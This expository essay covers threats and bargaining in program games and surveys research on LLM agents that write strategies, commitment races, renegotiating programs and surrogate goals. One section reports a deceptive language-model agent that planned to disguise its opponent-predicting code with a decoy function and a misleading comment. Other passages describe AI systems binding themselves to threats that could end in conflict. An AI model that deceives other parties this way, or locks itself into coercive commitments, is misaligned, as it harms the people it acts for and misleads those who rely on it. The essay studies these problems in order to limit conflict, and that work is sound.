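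Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They dropped Nash's condition about removing possible agreements and gave each player the same fraction of the most she could gain. From the disagreement point (0, −4), A could gain at most 4 and B at most 8. Each gets five sixths of that maximum, so A gets 3.33 and B gets 2.67, and B pays two thirds of the time. A still gains from the threat, but less than under Nash's solution.

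**Fairness.** Nash's solution depends only on how much the players like or dislike the possible results, so it is the same whether A is collecting a debt or robbing B. That is reasonable for predicting what two hard bargainers will agree to, but it is a poor basis for an arbitrator's ruling because it would reward A for being dangerous.

The objection about B's options seems the most serious for program games. Nash's theory explains why A would get the tribute if B has to negotiate after hearing her threat, but not why B should submit a program that negotiates.

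### What language models write

Researchers can also have players write programs and observe how the programs play. Early attempts were discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random.

Large language models can read and write code well enough to make the idea more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the names in the code were replaced by random strings, so it wasn't just recognising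 famous strategies by name.

They then had pairs of agents, both running on the Chinese model Kimi-K2, write Python programs to play against each other. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In each of ten independent runs, the agents wrote new programs ten times. Before each rewrite, they saw the other's previous program and the results so far, and the programs could read each other's current code while playing.

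Some agents had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves, and some could deceive their opponent where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged how each new program related to the opponent's previous one.

The programs did retaliate, but mostly with the ordinary kind of punishment from repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which punish a defection in the next round. The judge most often classified the cooperative agents' programs as countermeasures against the opponent's last program, but the programs examined each other's code most in the first version and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on the history of play.

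The agents also exploited each other. Agents that could deceive tried most often to exploit weaknesses, and only they used feints (programs written mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Those that only had to maximise their score mixed exploitation with defence. The gains were modest, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move, and told its programmer to disguise this with a decoy function and a comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The resulting program has neither the decoy nor the comment, and predicts the opponent's move openly. It picks the move that gives it the biggest lead, counting the opponent's coin as worth twice its own. This hurts the opponent, but it isn't a threat, because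 the program takes the coins regardless of what the opponent agrees to do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't measure whether any of the programs made demands. The judge had no category for a program that makes a demand such as "let me defect every third round or I will defect in all of them". It might have counted such a demand as attempted exploitation, or missed it. The setup would suit a study of demands well, because each agent reads the other's last program before writing a new one. A threat in one program could therefore influence the other agent's next program, whereas in a one-off program game the designers have to guess each other's threats.

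Which kind of agent prevailed depended on the game. Under replicator dynamics, the agents that only maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. The literature on tit for tat may have served as a focal point, since the models had probably been trained on it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that it may have influenced the programs.

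In a separate test, ten pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, without consulting each other, wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round in which both had cooperated. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, so the result doesn't show that the programs recognised each other's code.

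### When the players want the same thing

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini wrote programs for games in which both players always get the same payoff. It wrote a program for one player in response to the other's code, tested it, revised it using the errors and scores, and then did the same for the other player.

One of their games has an interesting selection problem. Each player picks one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table, where p is a negative number:

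| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | p | 0 | 10 |
| **Action 1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 10 | 0 | p |

Two outcomes have a payoff of 10, and players who aim for different ones both get the penalty. The programs reached one of them after a single update, because the player who writes second can see which action to match. They also reached the best outcome in the other two games of this kind. In a harder task, where two players must meet on a grid to pick up food, the results stayed unstable.

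These experiments did not measure threats, and the games leave little scope for them because a player who harms the other harms herself equally and both already want the same outcome. Only the model that writes the programs reads their code; the finished programs don't read each other's. The programs do contain messages to the other player, such as the comment "please keep playing 0" in the first player's program in one game.

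The tribute game would be harder for this method because it keeps whichever pair of programs achieved the highest total payoff, and in the tribute game the total is 6 at every level of tribute. Also, if the finished programs can't respond to each other's code, A's program can't make an attack depend on whether B's program pays.

### Strategies in plain English

In Glass's tournament, each strategy is a short text in plain English rather than a program. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two strategies and decides how the first, playing the dictator, would treat the second. The dictator can split 60 units equally or take them all. Every strategy plays both roles against every other and against itself. Extra units matter less to a player who already has many, so the recipient gains about five times as much from an equal split as the dictator loses.

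Of the nine strategies, the winner was Mirror, which shares with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always takes came last, because only the strategy that shares with everybody shared with it. The dictator gives up nothing by punishing a taker here, since taking is also the most profitable move in that round, so a commitment to punish takers is a warning rather than a threat by Schelling's strict standard.

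When Mirror meets a copy of itself, both sharing and taking are consistent with the text, and further reasoning about the text can't settle which one gets played. FairBot resolves this with Löb's theorem, and ε-grounded FairBot resolves it with a default action. In Glass's tournament, the outcome depended on the language model used as the judge, and the result was sharing. A judge model with different tendencies could have produced the other equilibrium from the same strategies.

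No strategy demanded tribute, and with only two possible decisions, one player could hardly ask another for an unequal split. But Cooperation Coalition did make a demand about third parties, since it takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with them. It shared with only three of the nine strategies, including itself, and still finished second. The strategy Chivalry treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from Cooperation Coalition, which takes from it in return.

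Glass finds two families of equilibria, one in which unconditional sharers die out and one in which they survive because other strategies protect them. The mixture of strategies determines which is more likely. A player that takes from an unconditional sharer gains about a fifth of what it loses when a protector like Chivalry stops sharing with it. It therefore benefits from exploiting unconditional sharers only when they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one.

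## What happens when threats collide, and what limits the damage?

A program equilibrium assumes that each designer has correctly guessed what the other will submit. If the guesses are wrong, two programs that each belong to some equilibrium can carry out their threats against each other.

### Threat and refusal

We can see how this happens in a version of the tribute game with only four programs. A submits either a threatening program, which attacks unless B pays, or one that always stays peaceful. B submits either a program that always keeps his money, or one that pays if A's program threatens him and keeps the money otherwise.

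| | B refuses | B yields to threats |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens** | 0, −4 | 4, 2 |
| **A doesn't threaten** | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

If the designers don't randomise, this game has two equilibria. In one, A threatens and B yields. In the other, A doesn't threaten and B refuses. The second is an equilibrium because A would get 0 instead of 2 by threatening a refuser, and B already gets his maximum of 4.

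But B's strategy in the peaceful equilibrium is hard to justify. Yielding never gives him less than refusing, and it gives him 6 more if A threatens, so refusing is weakly dominated. If B thinks there is any chance t that A's program threatens, he expects 4 − 8t from refusing and 4 − 2t from yielding, so he should yield. But A does better by threatening whenever she expects B to yield more than half the time, so B wants her to expect a refusal, even though he has no reason to refuse once he takes her program as given.

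B does have a reason to refuse if A's program might make an exception for him. Suppose A submits a selective program, which checks how B's program would treat a program that attacks every non-payer. If B's program would refuse to pay even that program, the selective program leaves him alone. Otherwise it attacks unless he pays.

| | B refuses | B yields to threats |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens everyone** | 0, −4 | 4, 2 |
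| **A threatens only those who would yield** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

B gets 2 by yielding to either program. If he refuses, he gets 4 against the selective program and −4 against the one that threatens everyone. If he thinks A's program threatens everyone with probability t and is selective otherwise, he expects 4 − 8t from refusing, so he refuses if t is below one quarter. But A may be confident that B will yield, and so submit the program that threatens everyone. If each plays for the equilibrium they prefer in this way, A's program attacks B's, and A gets 0 and B gets −4.

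Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé give a similar example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their owners to meet. Slot 1 gives the owners 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants pick different slots, the owners don't meet and both get 0. Each owner believes that the other's program probably picks the other owner's favourite slot by default, but switches if it faces a program that never switches. Each owner therefore submits a program that always picks their own favourite slot, and they never meet. This is called a subjective equilibrium because each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, even though those beliefs are wrong.

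### The race to commit

If B hasn't yet written his program when he learns that A's threatens everyone, he yields. If A hasn't yet written hers when she learns that B's always refuses, she stays peaceful. So each wants to commit first and let the other find out.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this can go wrong with agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, and not about whether someone's past bad behaviour produced their options. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

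As a group, these agents would do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing. But each gains by committing early, while the others can still adapt, so they may commit before they have thought things through. They may also commit without knowing about each other's commitments, like two drivers in Chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Threats can collide even when both sides mean only to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand beyond Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. If the players in the tribute game bargain knowing that A will attack if they fail to agree, Nash's solution gives B 2 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives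 him 2.67. Suppose A's program attacks unless A gets its share under Nash's solution, and B's program refuses to accept less than 2.67. They would fight over two thirds of a unit, and A would lose more than 3 and B at least 6.

Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems may do worse because they could bind themselves by altering their code, while people can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her sweets, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and describes his claims as weakly held.

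*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't have to hurry. It gives only two deadlines. An agent has to decide before it reads the other players' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for anyone else to simulate. Neither is urgent, so a sensible agent can think for as long as it likes before looking at what others have done. This is a good answer to the worry about haste, but two agents can think carefully for a long time and still settle on different ideas of what counts as bullying.

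### Choosing not to read

Kokotajlo points out that who is "first" in a commitment race depends on which commitments each agent already knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that learns of a threat has to take it into account, so it may be better off not learning of it.

In a program game, a designer can arrange this by submitting a program that ignores its input. If B's program always keeps the money, no threat can change that. If A's program attacks every non-payer without checking whether the refusal is firm, B can't avoid the attack by committing to refuse. In both cases, the designer gains only if the other side reads the program or correctly guesses what it does. If both programs ignore the other side's commitment, B's program keeps the money and A's attacks.

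A compromise would be to threaten by default but back down if the other side has already committed to refusing, as A's selective program does. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why both sides might reject this. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk.) Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may make the demand before either finds out about the other's. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if this happens, but the other could then exploit the clause by demanding a lot, so each may prefer to leave it out. For the same reason, A may not want B to expect a selective program, even though the selective program never does worse than an indiscriminate threat once B's program is fixed.

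Reading each other's source code can also cause conflict between agents that have made no threats, as it does between two CupodBots. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider changing their policy before they reveal their inner workings, so that they cooperate when they have positive evidence that the other side will.

### Refusing on principle

Some writers, drawing on two theories of rational choice, think a rational agent could stay out of the race by ignoring threats. Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other people's predictions of it. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Under both theories, B should consider how his way of responding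 to threats affects whether A makes them.

For the tribute game, the argument goes like this:

1. A threatens B only if she expects to gain by it.
2. A failed threat leaves her with 0 instead of 2, so she gains only if B pays more than half the time when she threatens him.
3. Her expectation matches B's actual policy, because she can read his program or predict what he will write.
4. If B's policy is to refuse, she therefore doesn't threaten him, and he gets 4 instead of 2.
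5. So B should adopt this policy and keep to it even if a threat arrives.

A designer can follow this advice without accepting either theory, since her program runs as written. The theories matter more for an agent that can still change its mind after seeing the threat. People dispute whether the theories recommend refusing. In a reply to a comment on the research agenda, DiGiovanni calls it debatable whether functional decision theory, as its proponents usually define it, implies that an agent should never give in.

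*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends giving in at random, just rarely enough that threatening isn't worthwhile. In the tribute game, B would pay slightly less than half the time. If he pays with probability 0.49, A expects 1.96 from threatening and 2 from staying peaceful, so she has no reason to threaten. If she threatens anyway, B gets about −1 on average instead of the −4 he would get by refusing. But threatening lowers A's expected payoff by only 0.04, and B has to know her payoffs to calculate how often to pay. If a failed threat left her with 1 instead of 0, he would have to pay less than a third of the time.

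The argument assumes that A's choice depends on B's policy. DiGiovanni objects that A may have committed herself when she expected B to follow a different policy. Threatening him would then have been a mistake, but she can no longer take the threat back. A threatener who follows the same reasoning as B might even deliberately make threats regardless of the target's policy, by adopting a policy of never making exceptions for people who refuse.

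How much this matters depends on how common such threateners are. Suppose that with probability t, A threatens B whatever his policy is, and otherwise she picks her best reply to it. If B always yields, he gets 2 in both cases. If he always refuses, he averages 4 − 8t, which is better than yielding only if t is below one quarter. If he yields slightly less than half the time, he averages about 4 − 5t, which is better than always yielding as long as t is below two fifths. So the milder policy beats always yielding over a wider range of t, but neither policy does if most threateners have committed in advance.

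**What counts as a threat.** A policy of refusing threats also needs a way to recognise them. A comment under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* uses a boulder rolling towards you as an example of another player whose behaviour is fixed. You should get out of the way, because the boulder isn't rolling towards you in order to make you move. Under both theories, you should give way to such players unless doing so makes them more likely to come at you, in which case you should stand your ground.

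The test is sensible, but B's program may not be able to apply it. Suppose again that A enjoys attacking a B who keeps his money, so that it gives her 3 instead of 0. She would attack whether or not he ever paid anyone, so refusing can't deter her, and he should pay to get 2 instead of −4. An A who doesn't enjoy attacking can submit the same program, but she attacks only because she expects B to pay. B can't tell from the source code which A wrote it, and the second kind has an incentive to pass for the first. This is the baseline problem again, since B needs to know what A would have done if he had nothing to offer her.

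### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé accept that designers will sometimes guess wrong, and try to limit the cost. Their programs work out whether a clash is coming and look for something better before they act. Each renegotiation program contains a default program, such as A's threat or B's refusal. It also contains a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both players. The program then follows these steps:

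1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run the default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same new outcome, play the action it requires. Otherwise, play the default program's action.

The two owners who wanted to meet could both use the rule "if we would miss each other, pick slot 3". They would then each get 1 instead of 0, and neither would have to give up trying to get 3.

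Being willing to renegotiate could weaken a designer's bargaining position if the other program punished hers for it. DiGiovanni and his co-authors assume she is certain that, if the two programs don't agree on a new outcome, the other program will treat hers just as it would have treated her default program alone. Under this assumption, renegotiating can never hurt her. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or its rule gives a different outcome, she gets what she would have got anyway. If the rules agree, she gets at least as much.

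But the rules must agree exactly, which brings back the problem of choosing among equilibria. A more flexible version gives each program a list of acceptable outcomes, and a shared selection rule picks one that is Pareto-optimal among those on both lists. Each program can also adapt its list to the other's, because otherwise a player who added a modest fallback might end up with it when she could have had something better.

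### A guaranteed minimum

With these lists, the players can guarantee that each gets at least the payoff from their worst Pareto-optimal outcome. For the two owners, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each owner's worst outcome among these gives a payoff of 1, so the guaranteed minimum is 1 each, which slot 3 provides.

To get there, each player adds fallback outcomes to her list. These give her at least her minimum and give the other player exactly his minimum, unless he would have got more without them. He can't exploit this by bargaining harder, because the fallback is no better for him than giving in completely.

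Suppose player 1 extends her list in this way. If player 2's program accepts none of the new outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some, both players like those outcomes at least as much as what they would otherwise have got, and the selection rule must not choose anything worse for either player. So player 1 never loses by extending her list, and neither does player 2. If both extend their lists, the lists overlap at an outcome that gives each player at least the minimum.

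The argument also assumes player 1 is certain that player 2's program will respond to her longer list, if at all, only by accepting some of the added outcomes. Because the argument shows only that she doesn't lose by using the longer list, DiGiovanni and his co-authors add the assumption that an indifferent player chooses it.

They prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this, even over many rounds that must each leave both players better off. Suppose each designer believes that the other's program will accept almost anything in the last round. She then offers as little as possible in each round and waits for the other side to give way. If both do this, they end up barely above the minimum. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, some beliefs leave both players within that margin of the minimum. The proof covers games where the possible payoffs vary continuously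 and no two players can get their best payoffs at the same time.

### Renegotiating the tribute

In the tribute game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are peace with any level of tribute. A's lowest payoff among these is 2, when B pays nothing, and B's lowest is also 2, when he pays in full. So if A threatens B and he refuses to pay, renegotiation guarantees them 2 each instead of 0 for A and −4 for B. That is the same payoff B would get by paying the full tribute, and the same A would get if she had never threatened him.

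None of the four cells in the payoff table gives both players 2, so the programs have to randomise. DiGiovanni and his co-authors allow for this by assuming that actions vary continuously or that players can share a lottery. Oddly, for both players to average 2, A must attack one fifth of the time. The two payoffs add up to 6 when she stays peaceful and to −4 when she attacks. If she attacks with probability q, they add up to 6 − 10q on average, which equals 4 only when q is 1/5. For example, the programs could choose peace without payment 60% of the time, tribute 20% of the time, and an attack on a B who keeps his money 20% of the time.

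So renegotiation reduces the chance of an attack from certainty to one in five. The two owners could fall back on a harmless third slot, but in the tribute game the only way to waste payoffs is to attack. Both players would prefer half the tribute, which gives them 3 each, and they can get it if it happens to be on both lists. But A can't safely add it to hers, because it gives B more than his minimum, and he might then remove full tribute from his own list to make sure of getting it.

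There is a more serious problem. If both players expect to renegotiate after a clash, the choice between threatening and not threatening looks different:

| | B refuses | B yields to threats |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens** | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **A doesn't threaten** | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

A failed threat now leaves A with 2, the same as if she hadn't made it. Threatening is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that B will yield, whereas before he had to yield more than half the time. B gets 2 whether he yields or refuses, and refusing no longer deters her. If A would otherwise have left him alone, the guarantee lowers his payoff by 2.

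This doesn't contradict the theorem, which takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. If A's program is going to threaten B anyway, B is better off with renegotiation. Refusing, by contrast, never helps B once A's program is fixed, but it may affect which program she writes.

DiGiovanni's research agenda compares the general problem to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks. It considers two conditions that B might impose before agreeing to renegotiate. The weaker one, participation independence, requires A to make the same demands whether or not B takes part. A can easily meet it by threatening everyone. The stronger one, foreknowledge independence, requires her to make the demands she would have made if she had known he wouldn't take part. This would help B, because A would have stayed peaceful if she had expected him to refuse and not renegotiate. But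 B's program would need to know what A would have written in other circumstances, and her source code doesn't show that. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether the stronger condition is necessary.

The agenda also reports a flaw in the version with lists. The program offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in this way, including one that bargains more aggressively because of the offer. Withholding the offer from such programs looks like a straightforward fix, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that it works. The fix would stop A from demanding more from people who renegotiate than from people who don't, but an A who threatens everybody equally would still qualify for the fallback.

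### Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Renegotiation is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how players bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in a 2022 paper about players who delegate a game to representatives. The players can't put probabilities on how their representatives will play, but they can tell the representatives to play a different game, chosen so that every result is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding result in the original game. Two countries on the brink of war over territory could tell their representatives to accept a lottery instead, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

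Another example is the surrogate goal, an extra goal given to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose B owns a worthless clay statue and builds an agent that treats losing it as being as bad as an attack. Smashing the statue lowers A's payoff by 1.9, slightly less than the 2 she loses by attacking. If the agent is equally likely to pay under either threat, A prefers to threaten the statue. B's payoffs below count only what he himself cares about.

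| | B's agent pays | B's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens an attack** | 4, 2 | 0, −4 |
| **A threatens the statue** | 4, 2 | 0.1, 4 |

If the threat fails, A smashes the statue and B loses nothing he cares about. But the surrogate goal doesn't reduce the tribute, and it hardly changes A's incentive to threaten. She now threatens if she expects the agent to pay more than about 49% of the time, instead of 50%.

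All of this depends on the agent being as willing to pay to protect the statue as it would be to avoid an attack. B has a reason to cheat, because an agent that only pretended to care about the statue could refuse every time and leave him with 4. If A suspects this, she goes back to threatening an attack. DiGiovanni suggests that B could compensate her for the risk by having the agent respond to threats against the statue that would lower her payoff much less if she carried them out. But this makes threatening more attractive. If smashing the statue lowered her payoff by only 1, a failed threat would leave her with 1, and she would gain by threatening an agent that paid just over a third of the time.

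The order of B's decisions matters too. If B first gives the agent its new goal and then lets it decide how to bargain, the agent has something to lose and will be careful about provoking A. If B instead decides how to bargain before giving the agent that goal, knowing that only a statue is at risk, he may be much more stubborn. DiGiovanni also warns that early rules can make a surrogate goal impossible. For example, if a developer forbids an AI system from changing its goals without human approval, the system can't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available.

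In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rest on commitments the other side can verify only afterwards. They also ask how hard it is to determine whether a game has any safe Pareto improvements. They find efficient methods for some cases, while others are NP-hard or at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

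A safe Pareto improvement makes a given way of bargaining safer, but it doesn't show that this was the right way to bargain. Oesterheld has raised this as a gap in the justification for the whole approach. If B's agent is going to yield half the time, he may well prefer one that also protects him with a statue. But he might do better still with an agent that always refuses, and the improvement doesn't help him decide whether to use one.

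### Disclosing private information

So far, we have assumed that A knows how much an attack would hurt B. If she doesn't, she may threaten someone who would rather be attacked than pay. Suppose that some Bs have armour, so that an attack lowers their payoff by only 1 instead of 8. An armoured B refuses to pay a tribute of 2, and if A's program threatens everyone, it attacks him without getting the tribute. Both would be better off if he could prove that he had armour.

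B may be unwilling to, though, if the only proof is the armour's plans, which would show A how to get through it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to players who have private information and can disclose it conditionally. B's program could hand over the plans only if A's program is certain to stay peaceful after seeing them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé think this framework could also extend safe Pareto improvements to games with private information.

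Whether disclosure is good for B depends on whether he has armour. If A threatens everyone, only those without armour pay her. The table shows A's average payoff and what B gets with and without armour, depending on how common armour is.

| | A's average payoff | Armoured B | Unarmoured B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40% have armour, no disclosure (A threatens everyone)** | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| **40% have armour, with disclosure** | 3.2 | 4 | 2 |
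| **60% have armour, no disclosure (A threatens nobody)** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **60% have armour, with disclosure** | 2.8 | 4 | 2 |

When 40% of Bs have armour, disclosure saves A some pointless attacks and leaves nobody worse off. When 60% have it and there is no disclosure, A wouldn't threaten anyone, because too many of her threats would fail. With disclosure, she can spare everyone who proves he has armour and threaten the rest. An unarmoured B, who was safe only because she couldn't tell him from the others, now has to pay.
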